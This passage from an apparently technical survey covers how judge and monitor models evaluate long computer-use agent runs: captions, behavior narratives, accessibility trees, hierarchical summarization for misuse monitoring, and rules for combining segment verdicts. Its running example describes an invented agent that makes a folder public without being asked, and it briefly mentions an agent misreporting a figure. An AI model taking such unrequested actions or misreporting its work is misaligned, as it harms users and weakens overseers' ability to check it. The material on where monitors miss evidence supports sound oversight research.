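| GPT-4V | Screenshot | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-VL-chat | Screenshot | 68.0% | 70.2% |
| Mixtral | Caption | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4 | Caption | 82.1% | 89.8% |

With GPT-4 models, captions and screenshots performed about equally well. With open-weight models, captions did much better, but the captioning setup also added a second model and trained the captioner. On WebArena, the agent succeeded on about 15% of the tasks, so a judge that rejected every run would have been about 85% accurate.

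Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, reran both versions on their own benchmark, with GPT-4o as captioner and judge. When the judge read captions, 67.7% of the runs it accepted were successful, compared with 67.6% when it saw screenshots. The results differed by kind of task. On VisualWebArena, where many tasks depend on how things look, the screenshot version did better, with 61.2% against 56.0%. On WorkArena++, a set of multi-step tasks in business software, the caption version did better, with 66.7% against 59.3%.

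Pan and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from each of their judges. Faulty reasoning explained half or more of the errors for every judge. Information missing from the caption explained about 10% of the caption judges' errors (roughly three cases), and misread screenshots explained about 5% of GPT-4V's (one or two cases). Captions weren't the main source of errors in 2024, but their share should grow as judges reason better, because reasoning can't recover a detail that the captioner left out.

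Captioning only the last screen also misses anything visible only earlier in the run, as any final-screenshot judge does. *AutoEval* (2025) extends the approach to every screenshot of a phone run. One model describes each screen, and a second compares the description with a list of states that the task should pass through, carrying important details forward as notes. The verdict can then use evidence from the middle of the run, but only if it is on the list, and a public folder wouldn't be.

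### Behavior Judge

Click coordinates also become meaningless once a caption replaces the screenshot. Pan and colleagues left this problem for future work.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, address it with a system called Behavior Judge. An agent attempts the same task several times, and the system picks the best attempt:

1. For every step, the software collects the screenshot from before the action, the action itself and a screenshot from three seconds after it. The wait gives delayed changes, such as a page loading, time to appear.
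2. If the action uses the pointer, the software draws a marker on the first screenshot where the action will land. It cuts an enlarged square from the second screenshot around the pointer's final position, and outlines the same square in the full image.
3. A vision model reads the action and the images and writes down facts about what changed.
4. The software puts the facts in order between the first and last screenshots of the attempt.
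5. A judge model receives the results for all the attempts in one multiple-choice question. It has to cite and contrast the facts before it chooses.

The researchers call the result of step 4 a behavior narrative. For an attempt with $T$ actions, it is

$$\tilde{\tau} = (s_0, \phi_0, \phi_1, \ldots, \phi_{T-1}, s_T)$$

where $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the two screenshots and $\phi_i$ is what the describer wrote about action $i$. (The judge's prompt, as printed in the paper, instead promises all the screenshots in order. That may be left over from an earlier version, but it makes the exact input a little uncertain.)

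*GUI Action Narrator* (2024) had already used the cursor as a visual marker for describing actions. Its software first had to find the cursor on the screen, so a detection error could lead to a wrong description. Behavior Judge avoids such errors by taking the cursor's position from the recorded action.

At 100 tokens per fact, the narrative of the invented run would take 18,000 tokens, including the two screenshots. Ten such narratives would take 180,000 tokens, while all the screenshots from ten runs of that length would take 2.25 million, more than any of the models listed earlier accepts. The compression therefore makes it possible to compare ten long attempts in one call. With GPT-5 on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, writing and judging the narratives cost about a fifth as much as producing the runs.

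The main ablation changes what the judge receives. GPT-5 Mini attempted each of 361 OSWorld tasks ten times, and 49.8% of the attempts succeeded.

| What the judge received for each attempt | Tasks solved by the chosen attempt |
|---|---:|
| A few screenshots at even intervals | 56.0% |
| A summary of three to six sentences | 55.0% |
| A caption of every screenshot | 56.8% |
| A behavior narrative | 60.2% |

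Narratives beat captions by 3.4 points, or about 12 tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that a describer should work from transitions rather than single screens. That is plausible, but the narratives were also made using markers and enlarged crops, and no ablation shows how much those contribute.

The comparison with raw screenshots is weaker evidence. To stay within the context limit, the researchers divided 50 screenshots among the ten attempts, five for each. The narratives therefore beat only a small sample of the images, and nobody tested them against the full set.

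Another experiment varied the describer and judge models. The attempts came from the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-30B and succeeded 33.3% of the time on average. With Qwen3 as both describer and judge, the chosen attempts solved 40.9% of the tasks. Upgrading only the describer to GPT-5 raised this to 44.7%, upgrading only the judge raised it to 49.4%, and upgrading both raised it to 51.5%. If only one of the two can be a strong model, it should probably be the judge, which fits the earlier finding that reasoning caused more errors than captions did.

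### Choosing the best run and accepting a single run

Behavior Judge picks one of several attempts without having to decide whether any of them succeeded. It returns an attempt even if all of them failed, and any choice is correct if all of them succeeded. A judge that is too lenient toward every attempt can still choose well, but the same leniency would make its verdicts on single runs unreliable.

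The published figures imply that all ten GPT-5 attempts succeeded on about 128 of the 361 tasks and all ten failed on about 74. The judge's choice could affect the result only on the other 159. On those tasks, the judge picked an attempt that passed the benchmark's script 78.4% of the time, compared with about 62% for a random pick.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then reviewed the 35 choices that the scripts had counted as wrong and kept only 12 as errors, which raised the accuracy to 92.8%. OSWorld's scripts do reject some valid solutions, but the researchers report no similar review of the choices counted as right, so the correction could only raise the accuracy.

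To accept or reject single runs, the judge would also have to reject the run it chose on each of the 74 tasks where every attempt failed. The experiments don't test that, and they give no false positive or false negative rate.

Comparing runs also helps the judge notice side effects it could miss in a single run. A folder becoming public stands out if one narrative in ten mentions it, but not if all ten do, and in that case the judge will return a failed run whichever one it picks. Its written rules cover some side effects, such as disturbing a spreadsheet's layout or leaving panels open, but not sharing.

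AgentRewardBench includes a judge, NNetNav, that uses change descriptions for ordinary verdicts. One model describes the changes between successive pages, and another rates the run from a summary of those changes. Only 52.5% of the runs NNetNav accepted were successful, a far lower share than with captions. The gap may have little to do with change descriptions, because NNetNav also ran on a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and its describer read the pages as text rather than images.

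*Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) provides a more controlled result, using agents that check each action after taking it. Skipping the step that describes the visual differences caused by an action lowered the agent's success rate by 6.70%. Keeping the descriptions but withholding the screenshots from the check lowered accuracy by 10.58%. So the descriptions helped when the checker read them alongside the images, but were a poor substitute for the images. This agrees with *EVIDENT*, where extracting the evidence in a separate step improved verdicts. However, keeping every image from a long run gives up the savings from replacing screenshots with text.

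### Accessibility trees as a substitute for images

Some text versions of a page, like the accessibility tree, don't require a vision model. Browsers build this tree for tools such as screen readers, and it lists the page's elements with their labels and states. It gives the exact wording on a button or value in a field, which a vision model might misread.

Lù and colleagues tested whether a judge does better with the accessibility tree, the screenshot or both. They always gave the judge, GPT-4o mini, the agent's reasoning and actions, and varied only how they presented the final page.

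| Final page shown as | Accepted runs that had succeeded | Successful runs accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Tree and screenshot | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

With both inputs, the judge accepted more of the successful runs than with the screenshot alone, but its acceptances were less reliable. The researchers take the lower reliability as a sign that extra information distracts the judge. The table supports a milder reading, that the second input mostly made the judge more lenient. F1, which combines these two measures, is 70.6% with both inputs and 70.8% with the screenshot alone. If a third of the runs had succeeded, balanced accuracy would be 78.4% either way.

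Only GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, was tested with both inputs. Three other models judged runs using either a tree or a screenshot, and all three accepted more of the successful runs with the tree.

Newer work doesn't show a general penalty for giving the judge both screenshots and the tree. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same three-way comparison on office tasks with GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Screenshots alone worked best for Word, and both inputs together worked best for Excel. For PowerPoint, the tree alone did about as well as both together. These judges could also inspect the live application with tools, so this isn't a strict replication. The three groups also had only 24 to 42 runs each.

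The last row of the table shows that without any view of the final page, the judge's acceptances were only 3.8 points less reliable than with a screenshot. The judge must have based most of its verdicts on the agent's own reasoning and actions. In *RiOSWorld* (2025), a benchmark of risky behavior by computer-use agents, removing the screenshots also made little difference to the judge overall, though it did matter for office software and account tasks.

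*OSReward* (2026) found that removing the agent's thoughts and actions lowered judges' accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of their verdicts, three times as many as any change to the images. Removing only the thoughts lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. A separate model's description of the screen could correct a false claim by the agent. But if judges rely this heavily on text, they may also accept a wrong description over a screenshot that contradicts it.

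### What descriptions lose

The clearest problem with text descriptions is that they can get exact values wrong. In one Behavior Judge run, the task was to make a photo's colors more vibrant. The screen showed a vibrancy of -17.0, but the describer wrote that the agent had changed it to 17.0, which made a failure look like a success. The enlarged crop is meant to catch small details, but the researchers found that it does little for fine text like this. Invented or misread facts of this sort caused 8 of the 12 errors that remained after their review. Pan's captioner made a similar mistake with a map. It left out the driving time and gave the public transport time as the driving time, and a judge reading that caption had no way to notice.

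Layout is also hard to convey in text. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a flight-booking page with a privacy dialog in front of it. An agent that read the page as a plain list of elements didn't recognize that the dialog blocked everything behind it, and kept trying to use the elements underneath. An agent with screenshots recognized the dialog but clicked in the wrong places. A judge reading only the plain list could mistake the first agent's blocked clicks for progress. An agent with a better-structured text version completed the task, so text doesn't have to lose this information.

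Change descriptions are more likely than captions to omit content on the screen, because they record what an action did. In the previous section's run where the agent misreported a figure from an abstract, a describer could accurately write "the paper's page opened" and leave out the only number that exposes the error. Change descriptions suit OSWorld tasks, which mostly involve changing files and settings. Their advantage over captions might shrink or reverse on tasks that consist of finding information.

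The amount of text can also bias the judge. Behavior Judge's agent could edit files by running code or by clicking through the application. In one task it had to hide spreadsheet rows containing "N/A". In one attempt, the agent did this with code, checked the result and stopped. In another, it didn't recognize that its code had worked and went on to try the task by clicking. The judge chose the second attempt, whose long series of clicks had produced a fuller and more reasonable-sounding narrative. Four of the 12 remaining errors involved similar handovers between code and clicking.

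Then there is whatever the describer considers irrelevant. Behavior narratives keep only task-relevant changes, which is how they become short, so they can leave out side effects. Here are three invented descriptions of step 62, where the agent makes the folder public:

| Description | What the judge can learn from it |
|---|---|
| "A sharing panel is open over the invoice folder. Access is set to public." | The folder is public, but perhaps it was public before the agent arrived |
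| "The agent updated the sharing settings so that the team can open the invoices." | Nothing about the new setting, and the stated purpose is made up |
| "The agent clicked the access setting of the invoice folder. Access changed from private to public." | What changed, from which value to which, and that the agent did it |

The first is a good caption. The second is a bad change description, although it reads smoothly and contains no obvious error. A describer that knows the task is about a team's shared folder might well write it, since that kind of expectation caused errors in Pan's captioner. The third gives the judge the information it needs to reject the run. The judge still has to notice one line among 150, but the input is 18,000 tokens instead of 570,000.

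The wording of the describer's instructions affects which of these it writes. *MobileWorldBench* (2025) asks the model for a detailed account of the differences between two phone screens and tells it to say so if nothing changed, which makes it easier for the model to report that a click had no effect. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), which checks single actions for departures from the user's goal, asks for a concise narrative of the "meaningful changes," so the describer must decide whether a permission setting is meaningful. A safer instruction for judging would withhold the task, ask for the old and new value of every setting or field that changed, and require the describer to copy numbers exactly.

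Developers can also test a describer before relying on it. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can identify an action from the frames one second before and one second after it. *EvoGUI* (2026) has 3,000 similar questions about web pages, including some about which of several screens came next. A model that can't tell what a click did will write unreliable change descriptions. Passing such a test is weaker evidence of reliability, because a describer can see that access changed to public and still leave it out of the narrative.

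## Summarizing in stages

A record with one line per step still grows with the run. At 100 tokens a step, the record of a 5,000-step run would take 500,000 tokens. Staged summarizing instead condenses many steps into one passage. A model summarizes each part of the record separately. If the summaries together are still too long for one call to the judge, a model summarizes groups of them, repeating this until the result fits. No call has to include the whole run, so the method works on records of any length. But each later stage works only from the previous stage's summaries, so it can't restore a missing fact and is unlikely to catch a false one.

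### Summaries of novels

The procedure comes from research on how people can supervise work that is too long for them to check. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. Someone who checks a summary of a novel would normally have to read the novel first, and the researchers estimated that collecting training data this way would cost over 50 times as much per example. They broke the job into pieces that a person could check quickly:

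1. If a text is short enough, the model summarizes it directly.
2. If not, the software splits it into chunks of similar length, preferably at natural breaks such as chapter ends, and applies the procedure to each chunk in order.
3. The software joins the chunk summaries, and the model summarizes the result.

The model could take in only 2,048 tokens, so the chunks were small. A first-level summary used at most 128 tokens to cover about 600 tokens of the book, and the next level combined 10 to 13 of these summaries. An average book had about 200 first-level chunks and usually needed four levels, each shortening the text by a factor of 5 to 10. The software also gave the model as many earlier summaries as would fit, to help with passages from the middle of a book.

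For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5, but their average rating was well below that of the human-written summaries. The whole-book summaries were also rated clearly lower than the summaries at any single level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next.

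The way the researchers rated individual levels probably widened that gap. Raters compared each summary only with its direct input, which above the first level consisted of other summaries, so a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake could get full marks. The researchers would have preferred to let raters check the original text, and thought this might have reduced the accumulation of errors, but they didn't because GPT-3's context was short and checking would have meant extra work for raters.

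Summarizing a passage without its context can introduce a false statement. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. A model that later combines the chapter's summaries cannot detect the error, because it does not see the original text.

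The method also loses details whose importance appears only later, such as a clue in a mystery, and themes that build up from many hints too small to include in a chapter summary. Agent runs contain both. For example, a price that the agent quotes at step 20 looks unremarkable until the agent pays a different one at step 130. If the summary of the early steps includes only "gave the customer a quote," the judge can't discover the discrepancy.

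Moving the boundaries between chunks changed the summaries significantly, even with other randomness in the model switched off, so a judge that reads staged summaries might give different verdicts on the same run depending on where the software cut it. Another model also answered questions about the books better from the set of summaries one level below the top than from the single final summary (21.0 against 18.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer). It therefore makes sense to stop summarizing as soon as the text is short enough for the judge to read.

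### The invented run in 15 blocks

Suppose we split the invented run into 15 blocks of 10 steps. Each block has 38,000 tokens, and a model summarizes it in 400 tokens. The judge then receives 6,000 tokens instead of 570,000, a ratio of 95 to 1.

The agent makes the folder public in the seventh block, which covers steps 61 to 70. The two screenshots that show this take up about 8% of the block, compared with 0.5% of the whole run. The summarizer is therefore less likely to overlook them than a judge that reads the whole run at once, and reading loss should fall at this stage. Martin and Roger's models similarly recognized harmful actions in shortened transcripts.

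Compression loss goes up because the summarizer has 40 tokens per step and must omit some details. "The agent changed the folder's access from private to public" takes about a dozen tokens, so it fits, but it appears only if the summarizer ranks it above another file name or invoice total.

If a fact has a 0.9 chance of surviving each level, it has a 0.9 chance of reaching the judge after one level. With a second level that merges the 15 summaries into one, the chance falls to

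$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81,$$

provided that survival at one level is independent of survival at the other. It probably isn't, since facts differ in how noticeable they are. If half of all facts always survive and the other half survive each level with probability 0.8, the average is still 0.9 per level, but 82% survive both levels. The inconspicuous half has only a 64% chance, and a side effect that has nothing to do with the task is likely to belong to it.

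A verdict that depends on two facts in different blocks is more vulnerable to loss. If each fact independently has a 0.9 probability of surviving each level, both survive one level with probability 0.81 and two levels with probability 0.66. The quoted price is an example, and 0.9 may be too high in that case because neither fact looks important without the other.

At GPT-6 Astra's listed prices, the input for the 15 blocks costs $5.70. That is half the price of sending the full run in one call, because each block's call stays well under the length at which the rate doubles. The summaries add only 6,000 tokens of output. A cheaper model could write them, though it might miss more.

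### Anthropic's monitoring of computer use

Anthropic adapted the method to watch for misuse after releasing a version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate computers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why ordinary classifiers, which score one interaction at a time, were not enough. First, some harms appear only in aggregate. A single request to click a button on a website could be a test of the site, but thousands of such requests could come from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Second, nobody knew in advance all the ways people might misuse the new capability.

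The system works at two levels:

1. **Interaction summaries.** An interaction consists of everything the model received in one call and what it produced in response, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. A model condenses this to a few hundred tokens under fixed headings, including what the user wanted, any effects in the real world, and metadata such as the languages used.
2. **Usage summaries.** A model reads up to hundreds of interaction summaries together, usually all from one user. It reports what kinds of use they show, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions.

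The summarizer's instructions are written for the decision its summary will inform. They define several tiers of harm, with examples of behavior for each, and require the summarizer to assign a tier as well as write the summary. Anthropic uses the tiers to choose which cases people should review. The summarizer is also instructed to flag plainly harmful use that the definitions don't cover, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives this way. Sumers and colleagues withhold the exact prompt so that users can't tailor their inputs to mislead the summarizer.

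A human reviewer starts with the usage summary. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the interactions it cites and a random sample of others. The citations let the reviewer check a claim against the original without reading everything, and the random sample guards against a misleading selection of citations. Wu and colleagues mention that a reader who has all the levels of their book summaries can likewise trace a statement back to its passage.

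To validate the first level, members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions, some from real users and some from colleagues testing the system. They rated each summary's accuracy and completeness on a four-point scale: yes, mostly, partially or no. For accuracy, 96% of summaries got at least "mostly," which the researchers considered good enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful. For completeness, 98% were good enough.

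These are strong results for an old model, but they don't measure how often the summaries omit a rare harmful act. If 5% of interactions contained one brief harmful action among ordinary work, a summarizer could leave out the action in two fifths of those cases and still write complete summaries for 98% of all interactions. Colleagues' tests probably made harmful cases more common in the sample, but the published percentages combine harmful and harmless interactions. "Mostly" also allows minor errors, which may be fine for finding a spammer but not for checking an invoice total.

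The researchers acknowledge that the second level is harder to validate because its conclusions about patterns of use are more abstract. They found the usage summaries very reliable in practice. They also compared the harm tiers with reviewers' judgments, measuring how many flagged cases were harmful and how many harmful cases the system flagged, but they give no figures. Reviewers opened the originals only when a summary already looked suspicious, so their judgments would also have missed any harm that the summaries left out. Apart from activity by people known to be testing the system, the worst behavior the researchers found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. This is encouraging, but it doesn't account for misuse missing from the summaries.

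The researchers say the work is at an early stage and could be improved. They were working on automatic measures of summary quality and on extending the method to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025) lists hierarchical summarization as a tool then in use for monitoring computer use and potentially harmful cyber use. In its first Risk Report, from 2026, Anthropic describes automated monitoring of most internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code, with human audits of a small part. By August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, monitoring had expanded to most other internal use of its frontier agents. This wider coverage isn't evidence that Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization internally, since the monitors could be reading full records.

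The method has spread to other research on agents. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to study how agents' behavior changes during training. The first level cuts each run from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, and the second cuts each batch of 36 run summaries to another 10,000. Fifty batches, about 90 million tokens, become 500,000 tokens that a final model reads to suggest hypotheses. This suits a search for trends, because a trend should appear in many runs and can still be found if the summaries omit some instances. It is riskier for judging a single run, because the verdict often depends on a detail that occurs once and that a summary could omit.

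| What the system summarizes | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Novels (OpenAI) | About 600 tokens to at most 128 | 10 to 13 summaries to at most 192 tokens |
| Computer use (Anthropic) | Up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred | Up to hundreds of summaries to one report |
| Agent runs during training | About 50,000 tokens to 10,000 | 36 summaries to 10,000 tokens |
| The invented run | 38,000 tokens to 400 | Not needed |

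In both Anthropic's system and the study of agents in training, the first-level summarizer reads a whole interaction or run in one call, so it can overlook things for the same reasons as a judge that reads a full transcript. Splitting long records into blocks would help, but someone has to decide where to divide them.

### Safe split points in STITCH

Splitting a run after a fixed number of messages or tokens can separate an action from its result, so that one summarizer gets a command and the next gets its output. Ye, Tan and colleagues say in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) that this distorts judgments of quality. Their system, STITCH, selects training data from the runs of coding agents. It first discards weak runs with a simple statistical model that uses features such as the number of tool calls. A component called the Trajectory Analysis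 Agent then examines the rest in three phases.

The first phase chooses the cuts. The system treats each thought, action and tool output as a separate entry, so its entries are smaller than the steps defined earlier. A cut is safe after a tool output or when a new user instruction arrives, and unsafe while a tool call is still waiting for its result. If $t_{k-1}$ is the position of the last cut, the next one is

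$$t_k = \min\left(S_k \cup \{t_{k-1} + L_{\max}\}\right),$$

where $S_k$ contains the safe points at least $L_{\min}$ entries after the last cut. For example, let the minimum be 20 entries, the maximum 30 and the last cut at entry 40. If entries 58, 63 and 67 are safe, the system cuts at 63, because 58 comes too soon. If no entry from 60 to 70 is safe, it cuts at 70 anyway, even if that separates an action from its result. And since the limits count entries, a single enormous log can still make a segment too long for the model.

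In the second phase, a model analyzes each segment $B_k$ together with a short memory $m_{k-1}$ of what came before:

$$(S_k, m_k) = f_{\text{map}}(B_k, m_{k-1})$$

(Here $S_k$ is the model's list of subtasks in the segment, though Ye and colleagues also use the letter for the safe points.) Each subtask has a description, a start and end, and a score from 1 to 10. The new memory $m_k$ is an input to the analysis of the next segment.

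In the third phase, a model reads the subtask descriptions and scores from all the segments. It assesses whether the agent had a coherent strategy, completed the task and avoided getting stuck in loops.

With the memory, a later segment can clarify an earlier one, but in the published formulas the memory isn't passed to the final merge. In the invented run, the memory after step 70 might record that the folder is now public, while the subtask descriptions cover only the invoices that the agent uploaded. Information about the folder would then reach the merge only if the analysis of a later segment included it. Passing the memories to the merge along with the descriptions would fix this with little extra computation.

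Ye and colleagues report no test of their splitting method against fixed-length splitting, only comparisons of models trained on different data. After training on runs selected by STITCH, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder solved 43.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 34.4% after training on data from a standard selection method and 26.6% with no extra training. For GLM-4.7, a much larger model, the figures were 68.4%, 64.8% and 66.8%, in the same order. The selection as a whole seems useful, but it also includes the statistical filter and the scoring of subtasks, so these results don't show how much the safe splits contributed, if anything.

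They probably matter most for logs that store every message separately. In the invented run, each step includes both the action and its result, so any cut between steps is safe. Another option is to let neighboring segments overlap. One of the memory systems tested in *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' long-term memory, cuts runs into segments of 5,000 tokens that overlap by 500. That overlap would keep a short message whole in at least one segment, but it covers only about an eighth of a step in the invented run.

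### Independent summaries and running summaries

The blocks of the invented run each got a summary written without knowledge of the others. The alternative is a running summary, which a model updates after every block. If $f$ is the summarizer and $z_k$ is the summary after block $B_k$, the two methods are

$$z_k = f(B_k) \quad \text{and} \quad z_k = f(z_{k-1}, B_k).$$

A running summary gives the summarizer context from earlier steps. If the summary records that the folder was private at step 40, the summarizer can detect the change at step 62. But the model rewrites old facts with every update, and each rewrite may drop one. Independent summaries avoid this problem, and separate calls can produce them in parallel.

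Suppose a fact has a 0.9 chance of entering the running summary and then a chance $p$ of surviving each rewrite. With 15 blocks, a fact from block $j$ reaches the judge with probability $0.9\,p^{15-j}$:

| Block that contains the fact | Later rewrites | Reaches the judge if p = 0.99 | Reaches the judge if p = 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 14 | 78% | 44% |
| 7 (the public folder) | 8 | 83% | 60% |
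| 15 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

For the public folder, a running summary matches the 81% of a two-level merge only if $p$ is about 0.987. Early facts are less likely to survive than late ones, so a running summary has some of the same bias toward the end of the run as cutting by position. Letting the summary grow would reduce the loss, because the model would need to delete less.

The best-known comparison of the two methods also used books. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to summarize 100 recent books with each method. The books averaged 190,000 tokens. Annotators marked every passage that confused them, and found 840 problems in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The most common problem was mentioning a person or an event without necessary details. But when annotators compared the two summaries directly, they preferred the running summary for its level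 of detail 83% of the time and the merged one 11% of the time. Overall, they slightly preferred the merged summaries, by 54% to 44%.

For a judge, detail may matter more than coherence, since an awkward summary that includes the decisive fact is better than a smooth one that omits it. But the annotators didn't compare the summaries with the books, so we don't know how many of the details were correct.

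Block size affected how running summaries compared with merged ones. With blocks of 2,048 tokens, an automatic check found that 78.6% of the sentences in Claude 2's running summaries were free of confusing passages, compared with 91.1% for merged summaries. With blocks of 88,000 tokens, the figures were 90.9% and 90.3%. The running summaries probably improved so much because larger blocks mean fewer rewrites. But Claude 2 also tended to leave out important events from the beginning or middle of those large blocks. Chang and colleagues describe a summary of a family saga that omitted the entire first generation. Current models can take in far larger blocks, so they need fewer rewrites, but larger blocks bring back the reading loss that splitting is supposed to reduce.

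Some agent systems update the summary after every step. *PRInTS* (2025) trains a model to score the steps of an agent that searches for information. At each step the model rewrites a summary of the findings so far, using the question, the old summary, the last tool response and the new step. If a judge of the invented run received only the final summary, the mention of the public folder would have to remain through 88 rewrites. Even if each rewrite kept it with probability $p = 0.99$, the chance of that would be 41%. *PRInTS* largely avoids this problem because it scores each step when it happens, before later rewrites can drop the evidence.

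*ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) uses a running summary as a web agent's memory. The summary keeps details only for the current subgoal and describes finished ones in general terms, so it stays about the same length however long the run gets. As with masked tool outputs, a judge may need details that the agent doesn't. By the time the invented agent enters the totals, sharing the folder belongs to a finished subgoal, so the summary would describe it only in general terms.

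*CyberEvolver* (2026), a system for cybersecurity agents, combines advantages of both methods. It gives each summarizer a preview of the original steps just before its block. This provides some context without relying on another summary, so all the summarizers can run in parallel. Each summarizer writes a short version of every step and can mark an output as important. The software then attaches the original output to the summary, so the reader sees the exact values. This protects against misquotation, such as when a describer turned a vibrancy of -17.0 into 17.0, but only if the summarizer recognizes that the output matters.

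### Writing for a known question

A summarizer keeps different facts depending on what it is told the summary is for, even when the reader and length stay the same. If it is told only that the invented agent had to file invoices and enter totals, it will probably use its 400 tokens on file names and amounts. If it is told that the judge also looks for changes the user didn't request, the public folder becomes one of the most important facts in the block.

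Anthropic's system is written for a known decision in this sense, and the explosives example suggests that its instructions can be fairly broad. But a summary that serves one question may be useless for another. Someone who later wants to know whether the agent worked efficiently, or whether it read private files, would have to summarize the run again. For the invented run, that would use another 570,000 input tokens and cost $5.70 at the prices above, compared with 6 cents to put a new question to the existing summaries.

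*BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei et al., 2025) measured this trade-off with 30 novels. Models wrote a separate 300-token summary for each of 14 themes, such as romance or crime, and another model used the summary to answer questions about that theme. The paper compared this with search-based methods, which index a book once and then retrieve passages for any theme. On books under 20,000 words, merged summaries by GPT-4o-mini scored higher than simple search (25.7 against 22.1 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers). On books over 200,000 words, the two scored about the same (20.5 and 20.6). This may be because the summaries had to cover ten times as much text in the same 300 tokens.

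It therefore seems reasonable to write summaries for specific criteria when those criteria are fixed, while search is better suited to a large archive that people will query in unforeseen ways. Miyazato and colleagues didn't test general summaries in that experiment, so it doesn't show how much the focus on a theme helped. In the same test, merged summaries scored slightly higher than running ones (22.5 against 21.9 with GPT-4o-mini), too small a difference to choose between them.

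A focused summary can also determine the judge's verdict in advance. *What and When to Distill* (2026) has a model summarize an agent's run as feedback for training, and the first sentence must state whether the run succeeded. That suits training, but a judge given such a summary would be reviewing another model's verdict. If the summarizer wrongly concluded that the run had succeeded, it would tend to choose facts that support this conclusion, and the judge would have little evidence of the error.

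*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its summaries of coding runs have four fields: the task goal, the context the agent explored, the edits it made, and an overview of its path. The summarizer is instructed to describe only observable actions and not to infer whether the result was correct. Summaries like these can help answer many later questions, but "edits" has an obvious meaning only in coding, and a general overview has no set place to record a change in permissions.

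*GenMem* (2026) stores summaries of past runs for agents to learn from. Its instructions give the summarizer separate fields for decisive steps, concrete evidence and weak evidence. If a run contains only a final answer, the summarizer must say so rather than make up a plausible procedure. Without the field for weak evidence, a judge can't tell whether a summary omits a check because the agent never made it or because the summarizer found it unimportant.

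A sensible compromise for judging is to give the summarizer the task and the criteria, forbid it to give a verdict, and require a separate list of every lasting change in each block, requested or not. The list should cite step numbers so that a person, or a judge with tools, can open the original. In the invented run, an entry like "step 62: invoice folder changed from private to public" would take up about 15 of the block's 400 tokens. The list would also be useful if someone later asked about deleted files or unexpected purchases, because the summarizer would have been told to list every change rather than guess which ones mattered.

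## Judging segments and combining the verdicts

An evaluator can judge each part of the run separately and pass up only the verdicts, instead of passing summaries up to a judge. In the invented run, a judge could read each block of ten steps and say whether anything in it was wrong, and a rule could then combine the 15 answers into one. The judge of steps 61 to 70 sees the two screenshots of the sharing panel directly, so its verdict doesn't depend on a summarizer keeping that detail. But a "pass" preserves less of a block than a 400-token summary would, so anything the judge misses is lost.

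A judge can evaluate a run by step, by segment of several steps, or by criterion. The evidence for a criterion can come from anywhere in the run, so the Universal Verifier collects separate screenshots for each criterion.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose the judge of the seventh segment objects to the public folder and the other 14 find nothing wrong. The rules then give different results:

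| Rule | Question it suits | Result for the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure fails the run | Did the agent do something harmful or unrequested at any point? | Fail |
| All criteria must pass | Did the agent do everything the task required? | Pass, if the only criteria are the invoices and the totals |
| Majority | What is the best answer when several judges read the same evidence? | Pass, 14 to 1 |
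| Mean or weighted sum | How much of the work did the agent complete? | 93% |
| Last verdict | What state did the run end in? | Pass |
| A final judge reads the partial verdicts | How do findings from different parts bear on the task? | Depends on the reasons it receives |

The top two rules have the same logic but miss different things. If the agent filed every invoice but never opened the spreadsheet, it would have done nothing wrong in any segment, and only a criterion about the totals would catch the omission. The public folder is the reverse case, which a check of each segment would catch but the criteria would miss. A judge of task success therefore needs both criteria and a check of each segment for unrequested changes.

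Majority voting works when the judges see the same evidence and make independent mistakes. If five readings of one segment are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Voting across segments does harm, because the clean segments outvote the one that contains the evidence. A weighted sum has a similar problem, since good work elsewhere can compensate for a serious fault. If the fault is given enough weight to prevent this, the sum becomes a rule that any serious fault fails the run.

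A final judge can handle conflicting findings. If one segment judge reports a wrong total at step 90 and another reports that the agent corrected it at step 110, a fixed rule would fail the run for an error that no longer exists. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* uses a final judge like this for phone agents. The judge receives the task, the evidence from every step and the last screen. It lists the conditions the task explicitly states, checks each one and gives a single verdict. A judge with those instructions would have little reason to act on a note about folder access, so a final judge's instructions should also cover how to treat unrequested changes.

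### How false alarms add up

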